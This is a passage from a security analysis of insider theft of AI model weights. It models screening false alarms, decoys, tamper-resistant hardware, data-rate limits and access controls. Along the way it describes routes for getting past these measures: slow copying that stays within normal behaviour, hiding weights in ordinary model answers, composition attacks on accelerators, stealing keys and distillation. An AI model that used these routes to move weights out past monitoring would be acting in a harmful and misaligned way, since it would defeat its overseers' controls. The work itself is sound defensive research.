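An employee flagged by the screening is about 43 times as likely as the average colleague to be attempting theft, which justifies a discreet look at the access logs. But the probability of an attempt is still only 0.4%, far too low for an accusation.

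| Assumption changed | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 1 in 235 |
| Attempt rate of 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 | 1 in 24 |
| Attempt rate of known American spies (1 in 2.55 million) | 4.2 | 1 in 60,000 |
| False-positive rate of 81% | 162 | 1 in 9,000 |
| False-positive rate of 0.009% | 0.018 | 1 in 2 |

For half the alarms to be real, the screening could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000 each year.

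Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection. Security teams often respond to false alarms by telling the software to ignore whatever caused them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in sets of detection rules. An insider who knows the exceptions could use them to avoid detection.

### Where the 2.1% comes from

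The false-positive rate comes from *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, March 2026), a test of how well ten language models find insider threats in a simulated company. An ordinary program decides what each employee does over 51 days, so Flynt knows who is guilty. Language models write only the text of messages and emails. Of the 2,904 records that the tested models search, 106 come from misconduct by three employees, one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. Over several days, the malicious employee copies files at night, compresses them and moves the archive to a cloud folder or a removable drive.

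Each model first read records from before the misconduct began and named anyone who looked suspicious. Most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 (81%). It later found the same two culprits as the other models, so a score based only on culprits found would not have shown this difference.

The 2.1% is a rough figure because it comes from one false alarm among 48 people. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, which would mean 22 false alarms a year at the laboratory. The clean period was also much shorter than a year. If the laboratory screened every month and the rate was 2.1% each time, it would get about 50 false alarms a year.

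The 90% sensitivity is an assumption and does not come from Flynt. All ten models found both of the culprits they were scored on, but two is a very small sample. A detector that catches only 22% of culprits would find both about one time in twenty.

No model flagged a culprit before the misconduct began. Flynt's program makes culprits behave normally until then, so there were no earlier signs to detect. The test therefore can't show whether real insiders give warning signs earlier.

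If a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, false alarms would fall to 0.09 a year and about one alarm in six would be real. But the two checks may make the same mistake. In the simulation, the malicious employee tricks a colleague by telephone and then logs in to the colleague's account. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight still rated the colleague as suspicious after a fuller review of his records.

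The main screening rule in Flynt's test flagged people only after two suspicious signs. This rule misses a careless employee who only leaves a password in some code, so Flynt added a separate scanner for that. An engineer who copies a model once, out of attachment, may also leave only one sign. A single unexplained copy of a file as valuable as the model's weights should be enough to trigger an alarm.

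### Scores that build up over time

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (September 2026) proposes a running score for each employee. The system estimates the probability that the person has become malicious and updates it daily from logins, file use, devices, email and web traffic. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because each update is then a simple addition:

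new log-odds = old log-odds + today's evidence

The evidence is positive if the day's activity is more typical of a malicious employee than of an innocent one. The system intervenes when the probability that the employee is malicious crosses a chosen threshold.

The researchers prove an upper limit on the average wait. Let g be the distance from the starting score to the threshold, d the least that a malicious employee's activity adds on an average day, and m the most that any single day can change the score. Then

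average wait ≤ (g + m) / d

If the score starts at 1 in 10,000 and the threshold is 75%, g is 10.3. With d = 0.5 and m = 2 (both assumed), the average wait is at most 25 days. If a careful insider lowers d to 0.05, the average wait is at most 246 days. Someone who copies the file in an afternoon would finish long before the score reached the threshold.

The researchers tested the system on simulated company records from Carnegie Mellon University covering 4,000 users, five of them malicious. In the best result, it intervened in 28.3% of malicious cases before any data left and flagged 1.54% of innocent users. At those rates, it would flag about 62 innocent users and stop an average of 1.4 of the five malicious ones in time. Two competing methods stopped almost none in time.

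Thieves were 12.5 times as common in this test as at the illustrative laboratory. With the same performance at the laboratory's assumed attempt rate, about 540 innocent people would be flagged for every thief stopped in time.

The mathematical proof needs no field data, but it applies only if the evidence against a malicious employee keeps growing. The detection rates also depend on the researchers' simulated thieves, who act impulsively because they give too much weight to immediate rewards. When the thieves lacked this trait, the system took 1.7 to 4.5 days longer to detect them.

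The researchers concede that a patient insider could stay within the range of normal behaviour by copying slowly. A thief would need to copy only 2.7 gigabytes a day to take one terabyte in a year. The researchers say that documented insiders don't appear to copy this slowly, but documented insiders are mostly people who were caught, and patient ones are less likely to be caught.

The design also allows for corrupt members of the security team. A committee of 25 people or programs recommends what to do about each employee, and in medium-risk cases the system takes the median recommendation. If fewer than half the members are corrupt, the median always falls between the harshest and most lenient honest recommendations. Corruption still reduces detection, and the share stopped in time fell from the 28.3% reported for three corrupt members to 17.5% with nine.

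### Decoy files

In *When Suspicion Adds Up* (November 2026), Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues analyse decoys, fake files or systems that nobody needs for their work. An innocent person may open a decoy by accident, so one visit proves little. The model therefore flags anyone who makes a set number of visits within a set time.

Suppose there are n decoys and two visits trigger an alarm. A person makes a first visit to any given decoy at rate v and returns to one already visited at rate w. The first visit then happens at rate a = n × v, and the second at rate b = (n − 1) × v + w. If a and b differ, the chance of an alarm within time T is

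1 − (b·e^(−aT) − a·e^(−bT)) / (b − a)

One of the researchers' scenarios has two decoys and six weeks of monitoring. A malicious insider with v = 0.5 and w = 2 per week has a 99.6% chance of being detected. An innocent employee with v = 0.3 and w = 0.05 has a 74% chance of causing a false alarm, which falls to 28% if v is 0.1.

The researchers chose these rates for illustration and had no field data. For each scenario, they looked for the design with the fewest false alarms among those that catch at least 99% of malicious insiders. These designs falsely flag from 0% to 74% of innocent employees, depending on the assumed rates. The 0% figure comes from designs with a single decoy and a three-visit rule, and depends on the assumption that innocent people never open the same decoy three times.

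Innocent staff might accidentally open a well-placed decoy far less often than in these scenarios. If each of 200 innocent people opened a given decoy once in 1,000 weeks, the two-decoy design would produce about one false alarm every eight years, while the screening described earlier would produce more than 30 in that time. Measuring how often innocent staff open decoys would therefore be a cheap and useful experiment.

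Decoys are less likely to catch people who already use the weights than someone who is searching for them. Mehrani and colleagues note that malicious insiders may recognise and avoid decoys, and the laboratory's 200 readers already know where the real file is.

The researchers also weigh the harm of leaving an insider undetected against the harm of a false accusation. When a unit of time with an undetected insider is ten times as bad as a false accusation, acting on the first visit does the least total harm in six of nine scenarios. When the two are equally bad, or a false accusation is ten times as bad, waiting for more visits does less total harm in all nine.

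These comparisons assume that exactly one of five employees is malicious. At the illustrative laboratory, the chance that any of the 200 employees attempts theft in a given year is only 2%. In most years there would be no thief and any accusation would be false, so an overseer who used the researchers' thresholds unchanged would act too readily.

### Would a hidden project show?

There is little published evidence on how often a hidden AI project is detected, so an overseer has to estimate the chance from the project's costs and equipment.

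Running one copy leaves few traces. Renting two chips for a compressed model costs about $4,400 a month at the price assumed earlier. The cloud company sees a name, a payment and a large upload, as it does with many legitimate customers, and would not normally inspect the files. Removing the model's refusals might add one working day on sixteen chips.

An insider who bought the chips would leave a more unusual purchase record. Electricity use would reveal little. If each chip draws 700 watts, two draw about as much power as a portable heater. Sixteen running day and night would use about 8,000 kilowatt-hours a month, several times what a typical household uses. An electricity company might notice that much use but could not tell what the power was for.

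Training a new model from stolen methods is much harder to hide. Five thousand chips would draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling and cost about $11 million a month to rent. One person could not arrange this without a supplier, a bank and a team knowing. A company or government with its own data centre could hide it, because the work would look like any other training run. Outsiders might see the project without suspecting that its methods were stolen.

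If the insider instead trains a model on the original's answers, the clearest trace would be millions of questions from one employee in the laboratory's usage logs.

Whether anyone notices in time also depends on how long the insider needs. Suppose that discovery is equally likely in every month and that half of all cases come to light within a year, as in the fraud study. The chance that nobody has noticed after t months is then

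2^(−t/12)

This formula puts 29% of discoveries in the first six months and 3% after five years, reasonably close to the reported third and 5%.

| Time the insider needs | Chance that nobody notices first |
|---|---|
| One week | 99% |
| Two months | 89% |
| Six months | 71% |
| One year | 50% |
| Two years | 25% |

The illustrative laboratory's value of 0.5 therefore suits a project that needs about a year. If the insider can do serious harm within weeks by running an unaltered copy, a value close to 1 is more realistic. That would raise the five-year probability of the whole event from 1.2% to about 2.4%.

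Fraud may also be easier to discover than a stolen model. Many fraudsters keep taking money, which leaves new evidence in their employer's accounts, while a copied model running elsewhere leaves no further evidence at the laboratory. But if the laboratory notices the copying, it can call the police and alert cloud companies at once, and the chance of stopping the insider in time is much better than the table suggests.

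### What surveillance costs

Screening for insider threats can intrude on employees' private lives. The records in Flynt's simulation include login times, telephone calls and chat messages, and changes in the tone of those messages count as evidence. An employee may log in at night because of a sick child, or read another department's files while preparing a complaint to a regulator. A company that collects these records learns about its employees' health, families and disagreements with management, and must protect the records too.

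False alarms would also affect many people over time. At 2.1% a year, an innocent employee has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in five years, if the years are independent.

Surveillance may also make colleagues less willing to report what they notice. In the fraud study, tips from employees uncovered about 24% of all cases. If we assume distrust would halve those tips, the company's detection rate would fall by about 12 percentage points, and its software would have to catch that many more cases to compensate.

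Heavy suspicion might even create the grievances it is meant to find. An employee who learns that the company investigated them for working late may feel less loyal to it. Fischer lists disgruntlement or revenge as a motive for 36% of volunteer spies. The model behind the running scores assumes that repeated sanctions make employees feel they have lost something and take more risks to recover it. But neither Fischer's figure nor this assumption shows that suspicion has turned a loyal employee into a thief.

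The laboratory's screening catches 0.018 theft attempts a year and wrongly flags 4.2 people. If a false alarm made a person ten times as likely to attempt theft over the following year, this would add about 0.004 attempts, well below the 0.018 caught. The screening would do more harm than good only if false alarms made people more than about 44 times as likely to attempt theft. For a system that flags 81% of innocent staff, that threshold is only about 2 times.

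This comparison favours the screening because it assumes that every true alarm stops a theft. If the system stopped only 28.3% of attempts in time, the break-even point would fall from 44 to about 14.

The laboratory can avoid some of these drawbacks by monitoring the weights more closely than it monitors people. An alarm that sounds when a large amount of data leaves the storage system doesn't require anyone to read private messages. It also applies equally to all 200 employees, so nobody has to be suspected beforehand.

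## How much does tamper-resistant storage help?

Tamper-resistant storage consists of hardware and facilities that let people use a model while making its weights hard to read out or remove. It should make copying the weights fail even if no alarm on outgoing data sounds. In the probability chain, it mainly lowers the second factor, the chance that an attempt obtains the weights, which we assume is 0.3 for the illustrative laboratory.

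### Why an encrypted file is not enough

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. If the laboratory encrypts its weights file, an employee who leaves with the disk but not the key cannot read the weights.

But a model works by multiplying its weights with numbers derived from the user's question, and multiplying encrypted weights produces scrambled answers. (Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models.) So a readable copy of the weights has to exist somewhere whenever the model is running, which for a busy service is all the time. How safe the weights are depends on where that copy is and who can reach it.

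### From the disk to the processor

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft, version 0.1, of rules for reaching RAND's highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wrote it so that AI companies could reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Many of the rules concern accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, because the weights have to be readable there.

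The weights start out encrypted on a disk. The key is much easier to steal than the file, since a typical key is 32 bytes, short enough to write down. The draft therefore requires each accelerator to hold its keys in a protected store that its host server cannot read.

Before an accelerator receives the weights, another machine checks what software it is running, a process called attestation. As the accelerator starts up, it records a fingerprint of its software and signs the record with an identity key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The other machine compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions and sends the weights only if it finds a match. If an employee has installed a version that saves the weights to a file, the fingerprint will differ and the other machine will not send the weights.

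The weights pass through the server's main memory on their way to the accelerator, and an administrator could normally read them there. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model inside a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. The draft requires the weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, which must block the server's access to its memory before decrypting them. Large models run on several accelerators, so the draft also requires encryption on the links between them.

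*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that confidential computing controls who can read an accelerator's memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. Someone who bypasses the access control, for example by attaching a probe to the hardware, can therefore read the weights. The remaining protection is physical. The draft requires chips that detect tampering and suggests that they could respond by erasing their contents.

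Some of the technology for tamper-resistant storage already exists. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor with confidential computing. In a joint paper on running models confidentially, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory isolation and attestation among the guarantees that a service provider gives. However, Jain and colleagues cite tests in which confidential computing increased response times by roughly 10–20%.

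Confidential computing can stop an administrator who has full control of a server but no authority over keys. It does much less against whoever decides which software is approved, because that person could approve a program that writes the weights to a file. The laboratory therefore has to trust fewer people, but it still has to trust some.

Tamper-resistant storage also protects only the copies kept in it. *AI Security Priorities* notes that current efforts focus on running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive material. If the illustrative laboratory's 200 people can still read an ordinary copy in the training system, locking down the copy that serves customers does not remove their access to the model.

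### Gaps in current accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues conclude that commercial accelerators still fall short of what SL5 needs. Their example is Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. If an attacker breaks into that area, the accelerator cannot protect itself. The draft calls for accelerators that control both functions themselves.

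The most important gap in protection against insiders is that manufacturers' threat models, which define the attacks a product should withstand, exclude physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a customer who mainly fears other customers of the same cloud company, but an insider may be a technician with a badge, tools and a reason to open the cabinet.

Checking each program separately can also miss a leak. Suppose one approved operation copies a small block of numbers and another sends results back to the server. Each has a legitimate use, but someone who alternates between them could move the weights out block by block. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism against it. One possible remedy they describe is an accelerator that accepts operations only in an approved order, which a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC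 demonstrates. Another is to merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of them leaks the weights.

Enforcing an approved order requires the chip makers' cooperation, and new security features in hardware take years to develop. Merging operations does not depend on them, but it may be more complicated for the laboratory to implement. One of the draft's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

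### The weight enclave

The draft relies on the chips and also places every system that handles the most sensitive weights inside a "weight enclave", a sealed-off part of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world.

Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature can run inside the enclave. Nobody can type commands and see the results, as researchers normally do. Each enclave occupies a single facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware at the boundary physically limits how much data can leave per second.

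Staff outside the enclave can still send the model questions and receive answers. At the illustrative laboratory, 200 people could keep using the weights, but none could copy the file with an ordinary command.

Research would become slower and more awkward. Someone who wanted to try an idea on the weights would have to write the code, wait for it to be tested and signed, and start again if it failed. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites have to exchange far more data than the limit allows. The draft suggests carrying encrypted drives between them instead, perhaps once a day, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

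RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a related but narrower design, in which purpose-built SL5 facilities protect trained models. The facilities would be divided into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Since the models' answers still have to leave the facility, a diode cannot replace a limit on outgoing data.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

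A limit on outgoing data sets a minimum time for removing the weights over the network:

days needed = file size ÷ (compression × daily limit)

The draft lets each organisation set the limit, so this example assumes one gigabyte a day. A one-terabyte file would take 1,000 days to steal at that rate. If the thief first compresses it fourfold, as in the earlier example of rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, the theft takes 250 days.

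| Daily limit | Uncompressed | Compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GB | 10,000 days | 2,500 days |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 250 days |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 25 days |
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 6 hours |

One gigabyte a day is about 93 kilobits a second, over 100,000 times slower than the ten-gigabit connection that could move the file in 13 minutes. At four bytes per token, it still allows 250 million tokens of text a day, or 1.25 million for each of the 200 staff. If that is too little, the draft suggests sending out only final answers and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside.

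The limit on the connection's speed holds even if nobody suspects the insider or notices the theft. A valid password, a convincing excuse and complete knowledge of the monitoring software would not make the connection faster. To get around the limit, the insider would have to alter the hardware at the boundary or find another way to get the data out.

To finish in 250 days, the thief would also have to use the whole allowance. Nobody else would then receive answers, which people would notice on the first day. A thief who could take only a tenth of the allowance unnoticed would need 2,500 days.

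However, each enclave with a copy of the weights has its own allowance for outgoing data. If one person controls the outgoing data of four such enclaves, that person can take a different quarter of the weights from each and finish in about 63 days.

A 250-day delay helps but does not guarantee discovery. If people notice a slow leak no faster than they notice workplace fraud, the formula from the discussion of detection gives a 62% chance that nobody notices within 250 days and a 15% chance that nobody notices within 1,000 days. Software that tracks outgoing data should detect a leak sooner.

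The delay also makes the stolen model less valuable. If open models lag by about four months, they would have matched a newly released model roughly four months before the thief got the last piece of it out. An unreleased model, or one with no open equivalent, might still be valuable after the delay.

### What the limit does not cover

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. A fast external drive that writes 500 megabytes a second can copy the file in about 33 minutes, and the network limit has no effect on it. The draft even requires encrypted drives for transfers that exceed the limit, so some drives will leave the enclave legitimately. Its physical rules, which include double sets of interlocking doors and a ban on wireless devices, therefore matter as much as the network rules. (So do vetting and two-person control, which belong to the question of who has access.)

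A thief can also get around the time limit by stealing a key. If the laboratory keeps an encrypted backup outside the enclave, the thief can copy it in minutes. The thief then needs only the 32-byte key, which a connection that carries a gigabyte a day can send out immediately. The time limit applies only if nobody can obtain a key that unlocks a copy outside the enclave.

The limit also does little against distillation, which trains an imitation on a model's answers. The earlier estimate used 64 gigabytes of text, which could leave in 64 days at one gigabyte a day, or sooner if compressed. Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and they call for other controls where this is not true. The size of the weights offers little protection when the answers themselves are valuable.

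Employees carry knowledge of training methods in their heads, so no machine can measure it leaving. RAND has published a separate framework for protecting this knowledge, with five levels of its own and a list of 44 ways an attacker might get it.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A company that sells access to its model cannot limit its data traffic to a gigabyte a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that such companies often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres daily. Someone who controls the server that runs the model could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers by choosing between suitable words according to a secret code. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect and decode the answers. The paper estimates that a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out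 this way in about a day if traffic were 1,000 gigabytes a day.

The proposed defence relies on a model's choice of words being largely repeatable. For each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can work out which token it should have picked. The system records the question, the answer and the seed, and a separate trusted server rechecks a random sample of answers.

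The recheck is not perfectly exact, because small rounding differences sometimes change which token comes out on top. In the researchers' experiments this affected about 2% of tokens, and a thief could hide information in those. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens. A free choice among them carries 17 bits of hidden information, since 2^17 = 131,072. If 98% of positions permit only one token and 2% permit two, the average is

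0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits per token

That is about 0.1% of the original capacity. Rinberg and colleagues call this two-token picture a simplification. Their proof for it requires, among other things, that the accomplice does not know the seed.

The headline result comes from a more cautious measurement. The researchers generated answers to 500 prompts with four open models of up to 30 billion parameters, then calculated the most information that the accepted tokens could carry. For the 30-billion-parameter model, this was under 0.5% of the traffic, which would slow the theft of a one-terabyte model by a factor of more than 200, from one day to over 200 days. If the thief first compressed the weights fourfold, which those figures leave out, the theft would take about 50 days.

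The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. At four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes a day is 250 billion tokens. If the rate applies to each token and the server checks one answer in 5,000, it would wrongly flag about 500,000 tokens a day at 1%, or 5,000 at 0.01%. Either way, the security team could not investigate them one by one and would have to add up the scores by customer or by machine. The researchers let the company choose how to group the scores, because the right choice depends on how the thief spreads the data.

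A small sample would be enough to catch a large operation. At two kilobytes per message, 1,000 gigabytes is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a sample of one in 5,000 would include about 1,000 of those on average. Checking an answer also takes less server time than producing it, because the server can process the finished text in one pass.

The method detects hidden data but does not block it, though a company could hold back answers until they pass the check. It also makes the strong assumptions that the thief has no other way to send data, cannot physically take the machine, and cannot interfere with the logs or the checking server. An insider who administers both servers would defeat it. The method offers no protection against distillation, because genuine answers pass every check.

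### Scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM is meant to protect the readable copy of the weights in the accelerator's memory. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, orderly stretches, so someone who captures the raw memory can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the pieces across memory, and only the legitimate software has the map of where they are. It also fills the connection between server and accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data through it.

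Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two known attacks. In one, they captured an accelerator's memory and tried to reassemble the model by testing different arrangements of the pieces. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. The added traffic also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

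The second attack reads data as it travels to the accelerator. The researchers simulated this attack on a small program that sorts images into two classes, without the special hardware a real attack requires. The stolen copy was right about 90% of the time without protection, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when the layers were shuffled.

The protection added almost no overhead while the models were running. Loading them took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and scattering the pieces took about another 1.5 seconds per accelerator. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. If the loading delay grows in proportion to model size, a one-terabyte model would take about 18 minutes longer to load.

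CloakLM works only if the server and everyone who controls it can be trusted, because the map is stored there. It might therefore stop a technician at a rented data centre who can touch the machines but not log in to them. It would not stop one of the illustrative laboratory's 200 staff, who can read the file in its proper order. Its designers aim only to make theft harder, and they expect attackers to adapt. The eight-hour test used an attack designed for unscattered memory, so it is weak evidence of how CloakLM would fare against a thief who knows that the pieces are out of order and looks for patterns in the numbers.

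### A sealed device for the weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more thorough solution, a tamper-resistant device called a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing that uses them internally. The device would take in questions and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

Banks already protect encryption keys in a similar way, with sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. But a key is a few bytes long and takes little computation to use, while a module for a large model would have to hold a terabyte of data and compute as much as a rack of accelerators.

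A secure weight module is attractive because it is simple. It would have so few functions, with no operating system or general-purpose software, that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it never leaks the weights. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor. Even the best confidential-computing systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The specialists consulted for the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their priorities and the module eighth.

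As of July 2026 the module was a proposal, and its design would probably hinder research. A device that only answers questions would not let researchers examine the model's internal activity, adjust its weights or test a new structure. Engineers could add functions for some of this work, but each would give an attacker another way in. A model with a new structure might also need a new device, and security hardware takes years to develop.

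The module therefore suits finished models better than models under development. If researchers keep an ordinary copy of the weights for their own work, an insider who wants to steal the weights will take that copy. At a laboratory where most of the 200 people who can read the weights are researchers, the module might protect against customers, cloud companies and burglars but hardly change the risk from insiders.

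*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two other ways to tie a model to its hardware. One uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that the weights work properly only on the matching chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. Both would make a copy taken from the finished product much less useful. But the manufacturer needs the original weights to make that product, so there would still be a usable copy to steal.

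### What this does to the probability

Almost all of these measures lower the chance that an attempt obtains the weights. They don't make a complete, readable copy less dangerous once it is outside. Safeguards trained into the model address that danger. These measures may also discourage some people from trying, but no published study has measured that effect or how much any of them lowers an insider's chance of success.

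| Measure | Factor it lowers | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, hardware keys and attestation | Obtaining the weights from disks or altered servers | No reduction in insider theft |
| Confidential computing | Obtaining them through control of a server | The loss of speed, but no reduction in theft |
| Weight enclave with a data limit | Obtaining them over the network; the delay also reduces the added danger | Nothing; the minimum time is arithmetic |
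| Inference verification | Obtaining them through the model's answers | A slowdown of more than 200 times |
| CloakLM | Obtaining them from captured memory or internal traffic | Failed reconstructions of small models |
| Tamper protection and secure weight modules | Obtaining them by physical attack | No reduction in theft |

If an enclave limited to one gigabyte a day also verified its answers, and both the limit and the verification worked perfectly, smuggling out a compressed terabyte in those answers would take about 137 years. A sensible thief would try another method long before then, so the 200-fold slowdown does not make theft 200 times less likely.

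An overseer therefore has to consider what blocked thieves do next. Suppose that, of the illustrative laboratory's assumed 0.3 chance of thieves obtaining the weights, 0.24 comes from copying over the network and 0.06 from everything else. An enclave that stops all network copying lowers the chance to 0.06, and the five-year probability of the whole event from 1.2% to 0.24%. If half of the thieves who would have succeeded over the network try another way, and a quarter of those succeed, the chance of obtaining the weights rises by 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.03, to 0.09. The five-year probability is then 0.36%, so the enclave reduces it by a factor of about 3.3 rather than 5. All these shares are assumptions.

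Some thieves may also switch from stealing weights to stealing code. In the earlier example, half of all attempts targeted code, and those attempts accounted for 7% of the danger. If the weights were perfectly protected and the other thieves stopped stealing altogether, that 7% would remain. If they all switched to code and succeeded as often as the original code thieves, 14% of the original danger would remain.

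## How much does limiting access help?

Even with the best storage, some people can copy the weights, approve the software that reads them or use the keys. A laboratory can choose who these people are, how many there are and what each can do alone.

### Five kinds of limit

Least privilege means giving people only the access that their jobs require. An engineer who tests the model's answers needs to send it questions but doesn't need to read its weights. Least privilege prevents theft by people who would otherwise have access only because it was convenient. How much theft it prevents depends on how strictly the laboratory defines need. At SL2, RAND still allows the whole relevant development team access to sensitive assets.

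Compartments limit how much one person can take. Suppose all 200 people in the illustrative laboratory can read all five of its models, and only one of the models could help cause serious harm. If each model had its own 40 readers instead, expected attempts on the dangerous one would fall from 0.02 to 0.004 a year, at the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year.

Compartments matter even more for training methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes compartments the main principle for protecting such knowledge. At the strictest of its five levels, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, so no employee can leave with everything.

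Time-limited access expires unless someone renews it. If each of the 200 people needs the weights for 5% of the year (an assumed figure), the laboratory's exposure falls from 200 person-years to 10. This works well against a stolen password or a sudden impulse, but much less well against an employee who plans a theft, because they can wait for their next approved session.

Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people out of sensitive jobs, and the two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone.

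### How many people need to copy the weights?

RAND calls reducing the number of people with authorised access a critical part of protecting weights against insiders. For SL3, the first level that covers insiders, it would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them.

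The first limit works together with a data allowance. RAND suggests that an approved researcher could receive one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need almost 21 years to smuggle out the illustrative terabyte, compressed to 250 gigabytes. RAND also suggests capping the number of accounts with an allowance, for example at 50. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could finish in five months, so the number of people with access still matters when each person's allowance is small.

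In the first example, cutting access from 200 people to 20 lowered the five-year probability of the whole event from 1.2% to 0.12%. This assumed that the other 180 could not get the weights out at all, but a restricted connection probably won't be perfect. If each of their attempts still had a 3% chance of obtaining the weights, compared with 30% for the 20, the total would be about 0.23%, still about a fifth of the original 1.2%.

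The reduction would be smaller if the riskiest people kept their access. In the earlier example, 20 attached employees were ten times as likely as their colleagues to attempt theft, and the expected number of attempts across the whole group was 0.038 a year. The people closest to a model may also need its weights for their work. If only those 20 kept access, expected attempts would fall to 0.02 a year, a reduction of less than half, even though the number of people with access had fallen tenfold.

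Some facilities also need a minimum number of people with access. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two fully cleared people to be present in its secure areas. Keeping two people there day and night takes 336 working hours a week, or nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with three such sites would need at least 26 people. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to cut access to the low tens, so such a company could give access to few others.

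### Five levels of trust

The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. Each level adds obligations to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Obligations added | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring | Background disclosure form, repeated every 18 months |
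| SenL-2 | None beyond SenL-1 | Disclosure form |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Disclosure form |
| SenL-4 | Accepting two-person approval, giving notice of travel | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | Form and interviews, repeated every 13 months |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least one of them must take part in any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval.

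The form is modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting adapted to AI work as an area that needs public-private cooperation, although the experts surveyed did not rank such vetting among their top ten priorities.

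Repeated checks can catch changes in employees after hiring, but they work slowly. If an employee's loyalties change at a random moment, the next screening is on average 6.5 months away for a custodian and nine months away at the lowest level, while copying the file may take an afternoon.

### What AI companies say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and had begun to limit how fast data could leave its systems. The announcement did not give the number of people with access. In its February 2026 risk report, the company still said it could not defend against sophisticated insiders. Two-person approval may stop many ordinary employees but not someone who understands how the approval system works.

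Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement shows the companies are interested in the draft, but not that they follow its rules. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5.

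### One mistaken person can be enough

Limiting access also protects against people who mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe situations in which several people could each act alone in a way that would affect everyone, such as by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the value of acting, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The person who most overrates the benefit therefore decides for the whole group.

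Suppose that releasing a model would be harmful, and that each person with access has an independent 1% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one person gets it wrong is

1 − 0.99^200 = 87% among 200 people

1 − 0.99^20 = 18% among 20 people

This can happen without anyone being greedy, disloyal or unusually foolish, because a larger group tends to contain a more extreme mistake even if its members are no worse at judging. If people's errors follow a bell curve, the most optimistic of 20 people overrates the benefit by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, and the most optimistic of 200 by about 2.7.

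The 1% is the chance of misjudging a single decision, so it is not comparable with the yearly theft rate of 1 in 10,000. Most people who think a model should be free will not steal it, but someone who does steal it for that reason has probably overrated the benefit.

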